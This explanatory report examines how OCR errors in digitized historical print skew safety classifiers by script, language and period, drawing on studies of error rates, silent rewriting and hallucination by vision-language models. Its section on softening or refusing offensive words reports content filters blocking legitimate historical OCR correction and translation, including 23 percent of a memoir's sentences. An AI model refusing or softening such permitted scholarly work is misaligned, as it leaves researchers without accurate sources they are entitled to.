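# How safety classifiers fail unevenly on noisy digitized text, by script, language and period

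## Digitized text, safety classifiers and the two ways to be wrong

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of a page into machine-readable text. Libraries have used it on tens of millions of old newspaper pages and millions of books, at first mainly to make them searchable. Developers now train language models on the same text. Some of it is racist, violent or otherwise harmful, and nobody can read all of it, so developers use safety classifiers, which are models or word lists that mark text as harmful or not, or give it a harm score. Researchers use the same tools to measure how much harmful content a collection contains.

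The classifier works only on the text produced by optical character recognition (OCR). It may miss a harmful passage if OCR garbles an insult, or raise a false alarm if OCR garbles an innocent sentence. OCR also misreads some scripts, languages and periods of print more often than others. The same classifier can therefore be fairly accurate on one newspaper and poor on another, and a comparison of the two may reflect scan quality more than what the journalists wrote.

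### Old print as training data

The main example is Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which the Paris company PleIAs assembled from text that is out of copyright or under open licences. The paper *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) divides the collection into six parts. The old print is in Open Culture, which holds 886 billion of the 1,999 billion tokens, or 44 percent, and about half of the words. The other five parts hold government documents, scientific papers, computer code, web text and a database of facts.

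Many of the books and periodicals in Open Culture date from the 18th and 19th centuries. Langlais and colleagues count 199 billion tokens in its US newspapers, printed between 1690 and 1963, and 111 billion in its French newspapers. English and French together make up about three quarters of Open Culture, while Greek has 4.2 billion tokens, Russian 1.9 billion and Arabic 0.3 billion. A classifier's average performance over the whole collection therefore mostly reflects two languages in Latin script. It could fail on every Arabic book and the average would barely change. It is often more useful to evaluate a classifier on each stratum, a part of the collection with its own script, language, period or text quality.

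Models already learn from such text. PleIAs trained two small models on Common Corpus. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* that another model, the 13-billion-parameter Talkie, learned only from text written before 1931, including some from Harvard Library's scanned books.

### From page to text file

Cargnelutti and colleagues processed 1,473,635 newspaper scans from Boston Public Library, and they illustrate the work with the front page of the *Boston Evening Transcript* of 28 August 1856.

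A page like this usually reaches the scanner as microfilm, a small photograph of the original paper. The Library of Congress, in its *National Digital Newspaper Program (NDNP) Technical Guidelines for Applicants* (2025), asks for greyscale images at 300 to 400 dots per inch. Operators straighten any page whose text slants by more than three degrees, because slant makes OCR less accurate, and crop the image to the edge of the paper. They cannot repair newsprint that decayed before it was filmed, or correct the filming, some of which was poor. Old newspapers also have tight columns and tiny type. Yarasavage (2025), in *Improving Machine-Readable Text for Newspapers in Chronicling America*, calls complete accuracy on such material "virtually impossible".

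The next step is page segmentation, in which software finds the separate blocks on the page. On the *Transcript* page, a small image model drew 40 rectangles, each around one unbroken run of text or one picture. In a test on 153 other scans, about 93 percent of the model's rectangles were correct, and it found 91 percent of those it should have. If software misses the gap between two columns, it reads straight across and mixes the lines of neighbouring articles.

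Cargnelutti and colleagues then ran two character recognition programs on every rectangle. Tesseract, a long-established open-source engine, reduces the image to black and white, cuts it into lines and characters, and matches each shape to a letter. The other program was a vision-language model, which takes an image and generates text, so its reading of a smudged letter depends partly on the words around it. On a damaged advertisement, Tesseract produced "Ste age Revs s may he found on", while an earlier version of the vision-language model produced "Storage-Rooms may be found on". Relying on surrounding words can also lead the model to add words that were not in the printed original.

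Finally, software arranges the rectangles in reading order, rejoins words hyphenated across lines, and writes out the text. In a test against hand-corrected pages, the ordering step put 81 percent of rectangles in exactly the right place.

Older text was digitized less cleanly. The Library of Congress requires one text file per page, with the position of each word. The software must recognize columns but does not separate articles. For *American Stories*, Dell Research Harvard ran new text recognition on about 20 million of the Library's scans, and it reports that the Library's own text scrambles articles, headlines and advertisements. This matters for Common Corpus, whose US newspapers come from the Library. The Library has begun reprocessing its early scans with better software and had finished 170,000 of more than 23 million pages by April 2025.

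Boston Public Library prints old and new versions of a 1910 funeral notice that illustrate the difference. In the old text, a mourner's surname appears as "a eyo", and "Oscar" stands alone on a line. The new text has "Mrs. Clifford Prevost" and, further on, "Rev. C. Oscar Ford".

### Character and word error rates

To score OCR, researchers compare it with ground truth, a transcription that people have checked and that counts as correct. They find the smallest number of single-character edits that separates the two texts. The character error rate (CER) is

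CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted characters, D the number of deleted ones, I the number of inserted ones, and N the length of the ground truth in characters. The word error rate (WER) has the same formula with words in place of characters. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) gives both, and points out that accuracy, computed as 1 − CER, turns negative when the software inserts more characters than the correct text contains.

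Langlais and colleagues cite this lightly misread line from the Open Culture texts: "They did not approach cer, but turned away and passed irom her presence". The page must have had "her" and "from". Two of the correct line's 71 characters, counting spaces and the comma, were misread, so the CER is 2/71, or 2.8 percent. Two of its 13 words were misread, so the WER is 2/13, or 15 percent.

The gap between the two rates is typical, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If misreadings occurred at random, a CER of 5 percent would damage about 23 percent of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵). Stray spaces widen the gap further. If the software had also split "turned" into "tur ned", that one extra space would have added two word edits, doubling the WER to 31 percent while raising the CER only to 4.2 percent.

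Both rates are reliable only if the text is in the right order. Beyene and Dancy (2026) write in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* that a system can scramble the columns and still get a perfect CER. That is true if the scorer compares the page block by block. If it treats the whole page as one string, the same mistake produces a misleadingly high CER. Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels argue in *The Character Error Vector* (2026) that the CER becomes meaningless once segmentation fails badly enough.

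A very low CER can also come from leaving out the worst text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish print from before 1918, reports a CER of 0.68 percent, measured on short passages corrected by hand. That figure covers only eleven of the twenty passages drawn. The other nine, nearly half the sample, were unreadable as prose and could not be corrected, because columns were interleaved or clauses stopped in the middle of a word. Twenty passages is a small sample, so the corpus as a whole may be better or worse.

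### Word lists, small models and large models

The simplest safety classifier is a word list. The makers of C4, a widely used set of web text, removed every document that contained any entry on a public list of obscene words. A list takes almost no computing power to run, and anyone can inspect it, but it doesn't account for context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that in one set of historical newspapers a listed insult always referred to a female dog or some other animal. Cargnelutti and colleagues matched their Boston text against lists of terms for race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, but only to help researchers find passages. They call the matches "naive" and warn against using them to judge any given text.

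A small trained model learns from examples labelled by people or a larger model. It converts a passage into numbers and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of harm. It can use context that a list misses, but it can also learn accidental patterns in its training text. When Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier built for the modern web on a sample of Common Corpus, passages with many capital letters tended to get higher scores, and words like "army" and "fear" seemed to count as signs of harm. They then trained Celadon, their own small model for historical text.

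A large language model can act as a safety classifier by following written instructions. The developer supplies a policy that defines what counts as harm and asks for a label or a score. Arnett and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to score texts from 0 to 3 in five categories: violence and bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A text that objectively mentions a stereotype or a violent act gets 0, and one that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence gets 3. Scores also depend on the model. Of the models they tried in 2024, GPT-3.5 tended to score texts lower than human readers did, and Claude 3 Haiku tended to score them higher.

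The large model is slow. On one Nvidia H100 chip, Llama took 205 minutes to score 100,000 texts, while Celadon took five. At those speeds, scoring each of Open Culture's 93 million documents once would take one chip more than four months with Llama and a little over three days with Celadon. A real job would take longer, because the average document has about 9,500 tokens and most documents would have to be split into many pieces. Arnett and colleagues therefore use Celadon to sort everything and send only the suspicious texts to Llama, which means that Llama never checks a harmful text that Celadon passes.

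### Thresholds and the two errors

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier starts to mark texts as harmful. Suppose people have read 1,000 newspaper articles and judged 50 of them harmful, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the following invented counts.

| | Marked as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful articles | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
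| Harmless articles | 38 (false positives) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a harmless text that it marks. Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, here 40/50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks, here 38/950, or 4 percent. Even at this low rate, almost half of the 78 marked articles are harmless, because harmless articles outnumber harmful ones 19 to 1.

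Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 46 of the harmful articles but also flag 114 harmless ones. Sensitivity would rise to 92 percent and the false positive rate to 12 percent. The share of the newspaper flagged as harmful would rise from 7.8 to 16 percent, although the true share is 5 percent.

OCR errors change a classifier's scores but not its threshold. A hateful article that would score 0.55 from a clean transcription might score 0.45 from a garbled one, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. If a second newspaper has exactly as much harmful content as the first but uses a typeface that OCR reads badly, the garbling might cut sensitivity to 50 percent and leave the false positive rate unchanged. The classifier would then flag 25 harmful and 38 harmless articles, or 6.3 percent of the total, and the second newspaper would appear to contain less harmful content than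 the first. Statisticians call this differential misclassification, meaning that error rates differ between strata and so bias any comparison of them.

How much harm each error does depends on what the developer does with a marked text. If marked texts are removed, as in C4, a false positive discards usable material, and there is far less out-of-copyright print than web text to replace it. Arnett and colleagues consider over-correction almost as damaging as under-correction, and they deliberately set lenient thresholds. They add up five category scores for a total between 0 and 15, and treat a text as toxic only if it scores 7 or more. Instead of deleting toxic texts, they have a large language model write a content warning or, for the worst cases, rewrite the passage without the offending content. An unneeded warning does little damage, but an unneeded rewrite could replace a historical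 source with something its author never wrote. As a safeguard, the prompt lets the model return a harmless text unchanged.

Cargnelutti and colleagues instead released their newspapers in the original wording with a general disclaimer, so a wrong match there misleads a researcher but doesn't change the text. PleIAs, by contrast, filtered Common Corpus with Celadon before releasing it, so harmful passages the model missed were published with the rest.

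## Kinds of recognition error: broken words, wrong words and silent rewriting

CER and WER count errors regardless of how each one affects the text. Misreading "from" as "irom" adds one wrong character, and so does misreading "deaf" as "dead". A reader corrects "irom" without thinking, but may have no reason to question "dead".

### Five kinds of error

A non-word error produces a string that is not in any dictionary of the period, such as "irom". Anyone reading the text file can notice it and can usually work out the printed word from the words around it. The dictionary has to suit the period, because 18th-century printers also spelled "employ" as "imploy". Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) therefore built the dictionary for *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* from transcribed 18th-century books and other historical texts.

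A real-word error replaces the correct word with another existing word. In one test, a model turned "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains". A spelling checker would accept every word of that phrase, though a careful reader might notice the odd grammar. The model also wrote "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced", an error that neither spelling nor grammar would reveal.

Boundary errors put a space in the wrong place or leave one out. The result can look broken, like "tur ned", or consist of real words, as when "together" becomes "to get her". In the second case, the mistake is detectable only from the rest of the sentence.

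Glyph confusions are mix-ups between letters with similar shapes. For instance, OCR often reads the long s of old print as f, and Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, found that the letters for "t" and "sh" can look almost identical in 18th-century Russian type. The term describes a cause, so it overlaps with the kinds above. A confused letter may produce a non-word, which a reader can see, or a real word, which a reader may miss.

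Finally, a vision-language model can hallucinate, which Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) define in *When Low CER is Not Enough* as producing plausible text that has no visual basis in the image or contradicts it. Mistaking a smudged "e" for a "c" does not count. In their test, models added extra names to clearly legible lists of names. Nobody could detect these additions from the text file alone, because the result still looks like an ordinary list. *Optical character recognition (OCR)*, a guide from the Berlin research centre ZMO, notes that errors in traditional OCR often show up as obvious garbling, while AI errors can be hidden in fluent prose.

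### Two models on the same 18th-century lines

Vesalainen and colleagues compared two models on 18th-century English print. TrOCR is built only for text recognition and learns from images of text paired with transcriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model. The researchers trained both further on about 195,000 images of single lines. About 62,000 of these had hand-corrected transcriptions, 68,000 came from matching scans to existing transcriptions, and 65,000 were synthetic.

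The test set had about 10,000 lines from some 200 pages, all from books outside the training data. Each model received one line at a time, already cut out of the page, so mixed-up columns could not affect the result.

| | Qwen CER | TrOCR CER | Qwen WER | TrOCR WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 0.60% | 1.05% | 2.48% | 3.89% |
| Colour scans | 0.50% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 3.40% |
| Black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% | 2.87% | 4.75% |

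Qwen made fewer errors than TrOCR throughout and lost less accuracy on the poorer black-and-white images. Most errors were small, with 82 percent of Qwen's and 77.5 percent of TrOCR's involving only one or two character edits.

In its larger errors, TrOCR tends to stay close to the letter shapes even when the result is not a word, as when it read "Celtæ" as "Celteze". Once it loses its place in a line, it can misread later words too, as when it turned the index entry "—; lords of, see Lords." into "—jects of, see hards."

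Qwen's errors are more contained and more often make sense. It modernized "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". These changes would bother a historian of spelling, but a classifier trained on modern text might do better with the new spelling. Replacing "Groans" with "Gentleman" is more serious because it changes the meaning. Qwen also replaced some word fragments with unrelated whole words. "Tarded", probably the end of "retarded" carried over from the line before, became "seemed", and "ward", probably from "forward", became "used". In another line, Qwen dropped "Vespasian, i. 6." from the start and transcribed the rest correctly, so the omission leaves no visible gap.

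Vesalainen and colleagues don't say how often Qwen made such replacements. TrOCR also produced wrong but real words, and the overall share of real-word errors did not clearly differ between the two models. The researchers base their case for a difference mainly on the examples.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) measured how often misread words became other real words in scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books. OCR developers have far less training material for such scripts than for modern English. The study compared five vision-language models with Tesseract and with Kraken, a recognition engine whose models had been trained on similar editions. When the vision-language models misread the letters of an Arabic word, the result was a real word 44.5 percent of the time, against 34.3 percent for Tesseract and 21.9 percent for Kraken. In Greek the shares were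 27.2, 21.2 and 17.1 percent. The Arabic ranking held even among the 946 words that every system misread, so it is not only due to the systems misreading different words.

Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating a word, added formatting code, or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. These failures were rare, and a reader would spot most of them at once, but they can greatly inflate an average. One model's 49 repeating Arabic lines had a mean CER of 6,894 percent, because the formula counts every inserted character.

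### Rewriting what the page shows

An experiment at Amazon tested whether models copy a misspelled word or correct it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered some of the words in 1,706 modern documents and rendered the result as clean page images. The altered text was the ground truth, so restoring the original spelling counted as an error. They scrambled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters in others for similar-looking ones ("stsnbard"), and replaced others with random letters ("xkpmewqi").

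The researchers scored the output with F1, which combines precision P, the share of output words that are correct, with recall R, the share of the page's words that the output contains:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When letters in scientific papers were replaced with look-alikes, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B lost 14.2 points of F1, and a much larger Qwen model lost 12.4. Tesseract lost at most about one point under any alteration. Vision-language models built for OCR mostly fell in between.

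Only part of that loss came from correcting words. Qwen3-VL-4B also lost 9.9 points on random letters, where there was no recognizable word to restore, so it evidently had trouble copying unfamiliar strings too. But when the larger Qwen model misread a word altered with look-alike letters, it wrote the original word 80 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for Tesseract.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger version under the same title, with 15 systems and 1,455 single-page web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, this time altering only about 5 percent of the characters. Every system copied at least roughly nine in ten of the scrambled English words correctly. Silent correction is common in vision-language models but not inevitable. Among the scrambled words that a system got wrong, the share restored to the original spelling ranged from 59 percent for olmOCR, a specialized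 OCR model, to zero for Gemini 3 Flash.

Scrambling some words on a page also caused errors in the words left unaltered. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose from 0.4 percent to 2.9 percent. In a separate test, the same model read one highlighted word at a time. It restored the original spelling of 8 to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters, and of none with eight or more. This matters for safety classifiers because many insults are short. Telling two of the models to leave typos alone reduced the extra errors by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

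These pages were clean and modern, so the rates don't carry over directly to old newspapers. But old print is full of spellings that a model trained mainly on modern text can mistake for typos. Karamolegkou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled letters throughout a text, the median CER rose by 11 to 42 points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for Tesseract and Kraken. Shuffling whole words made little difference, which suggests that the models rely more on familiar words than on sentence context.

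They also tested how far each piece of output depended on the image. For every token t that a model wrote, they compared its probability with and without the page:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was only 0.17, which looks like guessing from context. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was 1.97, so those wrong words depended much more on the image, and guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

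Models can also make a text look too old. Levchenko tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books of the second half of the 18th century. Several medieval letters had disappeared from ordinary books after Peter the Great simplified the printing alphabet decades earlier, but the models put some of them back. GPT-4o did so in 59 percent of files, for example by inserting the little yus in verb endings and omega in prepositions and prefixes. Levchenko suggests that training data rarely labels Russian text by period, so models treat these letters as general signs of "old text". The basic prompt, which asked for the "original Old Russian orthography", may also have encouraged this.

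A specialist could notice the misplaced letters in the text file, but most readers could not tell which century they belong to. Even so, the models were often the better choice. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a character error rate of 3.4 percent on whole pages, while Tesseract's was 21.6 percent on a sample of 100 pages. Other researchers have found modernization instead. *CHURRO* (2025), which presents a model for historical documents, reports that most vision-language models tend to convert old text to modern English characters.

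### Inventing what the page does not show

Gardella and colleagues studied 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Most of the archive is typewritten government documents on noisy black-and-white microfilm. People use it to investigate human rights abuses, so a wrong name can do real damage.

The vision-language models did well by the usual measures. The best, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7 percent, against 11.9 percent for Tesseract. But Qwen's mean CER was 11.2 percent, because it failed badly on a minority of pages.

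Close reading revealed errors that barely affect these figures. Models replaced people's names with other names and countries with other countries, usually where the original was perfectly legible. Where part of the page was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words despite instructions in the prompt to mark such text as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same part, which suggests that the words did not come from the page. A reader could catch this by comparing two transcriptions, but not from a single text file. Gardella and colleagues give examples of such inventions but do not count them, so the study does not establish how often they occur.

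Silent rewrites seem to be rare on clean modern print. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared nine conversion tools on a 317-page Canadian report about a mass killing. Gemini changed the source text only four times in about 70,000 words, and no more than twice per run after the testers told it to copy the text exactly. But Mistral's OCR service turned Portapique, the village where the killings began, into "Portuguese" in all five runs, so running it again would not have exposed the mistake. ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, dropped some accents but did not reword anything.

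Some archives prefer visible errors. *Lighthouse* (2026), a project to build a digital assistant for civil rights archives, kept its existing OCR transcripts instead of making new ones with vision-language models, because it considered losing information better than fabricating it. Many of the old transcripts of handwriting had substantial errors, and the project discarded those missing most of their content.

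### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose a newspaper article has 1,000 words and 6,000 characters, and is labeled harmful only because of one six-letter insult. If OCR replaces the insult with another six-letter word and makes no other errors, the CER is at most 6/6,000, or 0.1 percent. That is a sixth of Qwen's rate in the test by Vesalainen and colleagues. Losing one word matters less when the whole article is hateful, but a low CER alone does not show that the few words deciding a harm label survived.

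Some words and letters are also misread more often than others. In Levchenko's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.8 percent of the period-specific letters wrong, almost three times its overall CER. Gardella and colleagues argue that names and dates are especially at risk because they are hard to predict from the surrounding text. An unusual or dialect spelling of a slur might be vulnerable for a similar reason, though neither study tested slurs.

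Two systems with the same CER can also spread their errors differently. In the study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR both had a median CER of 4.1 percent on the Greek pages, but Kraken transcribed 53 percent of the lines without error and LightOnOCR only 27 percent. A classifier that scores short passages could therefore receive many more damaged passages from LightOnOCR than from Kraken.

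### Do models soften or refuse offensive words?

Vision-language models might also transcribe offensive words less accurately than other words. Developers train many of these models to avoid producing abuse, but an accurate transcription of a racist page includes every slur on it. A model could substitute a milder word, omit the slur or refuse to transcribe the page. Such errors would be concentrated in the text that a safety classifier should catch.

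A search found no studies that measure this in OCR. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *Historical Ink* (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to correct OCR text from 19th-century Latin American newspapers. The project ran the model through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content policy blocked 2,899 rows, or 4.5 percent, as harmful, violent or sexual. If such rows stay in a collection uncorrected, its most violent passages will miss any improvement made to the rest.

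In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria. The safety filters still blocked 174 of 755 sentences (23 percent) after two attempts. They also blocked 19 percent of the sentences in a German version, so the content probably mattered more than the rarity of Ottoman Turkish. A softened slur would be harder to notice than a blocked sentence because it would leave no gap in the text.

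Neither result shows that a model would refuse to transcribe the same words from an image. Lee and colleagues checked for refusals in their larger OCR test, and refusal was not the main type of failure for any model. But their text came from the filtered C4 collection, so it probably contained little that a model would refuse to transcribe. Gardella and colleagues found transcriptions with large parts missing and linked some of the breakdowns to long rows of dots. They did not examine whether the subject of the missing text contributed to the omissions.

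## Where recognition errors concentrate: scripts, languages and periods of print

In the tests for *CHURRO*, a leading vision-language model of 2025 transcribed old Dutch print almost perfectly but got almost nothing right on old Chinese print. The script explains part of such a gap, but the typeface, page layout and age of the software can matter just as much.

### Scripts

In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues compared 158 scripts, far more than earlier tests covered. They rendered 16,375 short pieces of real text, mostly single sentences, as images in digital fonts and asked 14 vision-language models to transcribe the images. A transcription counted as almost perfect if its CER was at most 5 percent. The scoring was lenient, since the researchers ignored spaces, tried four versions of each output, such as one in lower case, and kept the best score.

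| Scripts | Almost perfect, best model | Almost perfect, average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Nine other scripts common on the web | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| The remaining 148 scripts | 7.7% | 2.3% |

The nine common scripts are Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari (used for Hindi), Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Greek, Hebrew and Thai. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the best score in every group, though two small OCR models tied with it on the 148 rarer scripts. The rarer scripts include ancient ones such as Linear B, but also Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. The 7.7 percent figure is an average that counts each script equally, so it is not an estimate for Khmer or any other single script.

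When a model cannot read a script, it usually outputs text anyway. Averaged over scripts and models, only 12.5 percent of outputs were in the right script. Another 68.4 percent were in the wrong script, 13.1 percent were junk such as endless digits, and 6 percent were empty. One model, dots.ocr, was an exception and returned nothing 42 percent of the time.

Models that output the wrong script usually substitute Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, which are common in training data. Sometimes they substitute a script related to the one on the page, turning Coptic into Greek or Syriac into Arabic. Kargaran and colleagues think that the models detect text and map it onto the nearest script they have learned. A page of Gujarati may therefore come out in Devanagari. Software that sorts a collection by script would then put the page in the wrong stratum, and a safety classifier for Hindi would score words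 that are not on the page.

Telling a model which script it is looking at rarely helps. In one test, GPT-4.1 received the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image, which is more than a library would normally know. The score did not change for 125 of 149 scripts. Chinese gained the most, more than 20 points, because GPT-4.1 had been writing common characters in place of rare ones that look similar. For most of the rarer scripts, the model could not recognize the letters.

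These images came from fonts, so they have no columns, worn type or old letter shapes. Latin also had 1,907 font families, while each of the 148 rarer scripts typically had one. A second set of images added paper texture, spreading ink and blur. On that set, the share of almost perfect Latin sentences fell by 14 percent for GPT-4.1 and by 20 percent for olmOCR-2, and the six models in this part of the test generally lost more points on the nine common scripts than on Latin. Real historical pages are probably harder still, but the test did not include the largest models, which may read more scripts.

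### Languages that share a script

A script's average score can also hide large differences between languages. Kargaran and colleagues found that most models had a median score above 90 percent across Latin-script languages, but a few languages scored far lower. Models often confuse letters that English lacks with similar English ones, such as the Icelandic þ with p. Arabic had the widest spread of the four scripts they examined in this way. Given Arabic script, models usually produced Arabic letters, but often the wrong ones. Many of the letters look alike, and the languages that use the script have adapted it differently.

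Kazakh allows a comparison of scripts within a single language. Its speakers mostly write it in Cyrillic in Central Asia, in Arabic script in China and Iran, and in Latin script in Turkey and Europe. *KazakhOCR* (Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026) tested three small vision-language models and Tesseract on 200 synthetic images per script, with varied fonts, colours and noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed best overall of the three vision-language models.

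| Kazakh in | Qwen CER | Tesseract CER | Qwen WER | Tesseract WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic script | 5.3% | 4.3% | 13.4% | 30.3% |
| Latin script | 26.4% | 11.4% | 57.4% | 51.6% |
| Arabic script | 35.5% | 15.0% | 90.0% | 47.5% |

All three models did best on Cyrillic and worst on Arabic script, and Tesseract's character error rates put the scripts in the same order. Latin script did worse than Cyrillic, although OCR generally reads Latin best. Software had converted these Latin texts from Cyrillic into a spelling full of accented letters, which the models had probably seldom seen. The Arabic-script texts came from a different source, so their content may also explain some of the gap.

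On Cyrillic text, Tesseract got slightly more characters right than Qwen but misread more than twice as many words, so a filter that relies on a word list would miss more insults in Tesseract's output.

Gagnier and colleagues also had the models identify the language. No model identified more than 1.1 percent of the Arabic-script texts as Kazakh, and the models usually labeled the texts Arabic, Persian or Kurdish. A developer who uses such a model to pick a classifier for each text would therefore often pick one for the wrong language.

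### Real historical pages

The *CHURRO* researchers, from Stanford University, combined 155 collections of historical documents that people had already transcribed. Their test set has 30 pages for each of 18 languages in print and 21 in handwriting. They scored each page by similarity:

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

A perfect copy scores 100 percent. The score covers the whole page, so it drops if the software reads columns in the wrong order. The table gives scores on some of the printed languages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Azure OCR, a commercial service that finds blocks of text before reading them.

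| Printed language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Azure OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| Bangla | 94.5% | 15.3% |
| English | 93.3% | 86.1% |
| German | 76.9% | 77.9% |
| Romanian | 66.3% | 50.7% |
| Japanese | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Finnish | 55.3% | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 6.6% | 9.4% |

This order differs from what the font-based test would suggest. That test puts Bangla in its group of 148 rarer scripts, yet Gemini read old Bangla print slightly better than old English print. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet but scored lower than every language except Chinese. A likely reason is that blackletter type was common in Finnish newspapers.

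The characters are not the main problem with Chinese either, since Gemini scored 74.6 percent on handwritten Chinese pages. The printed set contains many two-page newspaper images with vertical text, irregularly shaped articles and scattered Latin letters. Choosing the best system's output for each of these pages would still give an average of only 14.4 percent.

Handwriting was harder than print for most languages that appear in both sets. Gemini's score for Sanskrit fell from 89.7 percent in print to 15.8 percent in handwriting. In a close reading of 50 outputs from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 42 percent had serious mistakes in reading order and 36 percent had major hallucinations. Given an 18th-century Dutch letter that it could not read, the model wrote "This is a letter" in Dutch.

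With 30 pages per language, these scores depend heavily on which documents scholars happened to transcribe. One language may have neat books and another crowded newspapers, so the table does not rank the languages by difficulty. The collection also has no languages native to Africa, so nobody can infer from it how well OCR would read an old newspaper in Amharic or Yoruba.

### Old letters and blackletter type

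English printers used the long s until about 1800, and an engine trained on modern fonts has no category for it. *OCR of historical printings with an application to building diachronic corpora*, a 2016 study of German herbals, notes that commercial software often got only about 85 percent of characters right, even in old books with regular roman type. An engine trained on the old typefaces got 94 to 99 percent right on the study's test books. Books from before 1501 were harder still, and *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models* (2016) cites a judgement that commercial engines were completely useless for them. Modern vision-language models do much better on old print, but many libraries still hold text from the earlier engines.

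Blackletter, also called Gothic or Fraktur, affects far more pages. European newspapers used it widely in the 19th and early 20th centuries, especially in Germany and the Nordic countries. *Europeana Newspapers OCR Workflow Evaluation* (Pletschacher, Clausner and Antonacopoulos, 2015) measured its effect in a project that processed more than 11 million pages from European libraries. It compared the OCR text of 600 pages with ground truth and counted correct words regardless of order. The success rate was 81.4 percent for roman type, 67.3 percent for blackletter and 64 percent for pages that mixed the two, where the engine also had to identify the type.

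Latin and Cyrillic scripts scored about the same, at 74.4 and 75.4 percent, while Yiddish, which uses Hebrew letters, scored only 36.5 percent. These figures are rough because the groups varied in size. But a 14-point gap between typefaces within one alphabet is enough to distort a comparison between, say, German newspapers in blackletter and French ones in roman type.

Spelling reforms also affect recognition errors, because vision-language models sometimes modernize old spellings or make them look older than they are. Countries reformed their spelling at different times, so texts published in the same year can have familiar spelling in one language and unfamiliar spelling in another.

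### Decades, columns and microfilm

Text recognition software often makes more errors on older newspapers. For *American Stories*, Dell Research Harvard checked its text recognition against hand transcriptions of a few dozen lines per decade. The same software had a character error rate of 8.9 percent for the 1850s and 1.8 percent for the 1910s. With so few lines, the figure for any one decade is rough, but the drop is large.

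This difference in character accuracy can have a larger effect on a word list, which matches a word only if every letter is right. If misreadings occurred at random, a six-letter insult would be read correctly 57 percent of the time at the earlier rate (0.911⁶) and 90 percent of the time at the later one (0.982⁶). A newspaper that printed the insult equally often in both decades would appear to use it more than one and a half times as often in the 1910s as in the earlier decade.

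Some old text never reaches the classifier. Dell Research Harvard used an image model to mark blocks as illegible if a person could read fewer than half of the words without context. It left out the illegible blocks, about 6 percent of article blocks, and classed another 18 percent as borderline. The illegible share varied by year and place, so the remaining articles are not a representative sample of what newspapers printed. The project also skipped newspapers in languages other than English because standard OCR tends to read them poorly.

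Finnish newspapers do not follow the American trend. In *How to do lexical quality estimation*, Kettunen and Pääkkönen (2016) examined about 2.4 billion words from the National Library of Finland's newspapers of 1771 to 1910. This was too much text to check by hand, so they counted the words that a Finnish analysis program recognized. The share was mostly between 65 and 77 percent, with no steady rise over the decades.

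This share only approximates accuracy, because the program rejects some correct old words and accepts some misreadings. In seven small samples that the library had checked against correct text, word accuracy ranged from about 60 to 90 percent, with a mean of 75. Kettunen and Pääkkönen cite a similar figure, 78 percent, for the British Library's 19th-century newspapers.

They suggest that two changes cancelled each other out. Finnish spelling and vocabulary became more modern during the 19th century, so the program should have recognized more words. But newspapers added columns and shrank their type, which probably caused more OCR errors. If so, a Finnish newspaper from 1900 could contain more misreadings than one from 1830.

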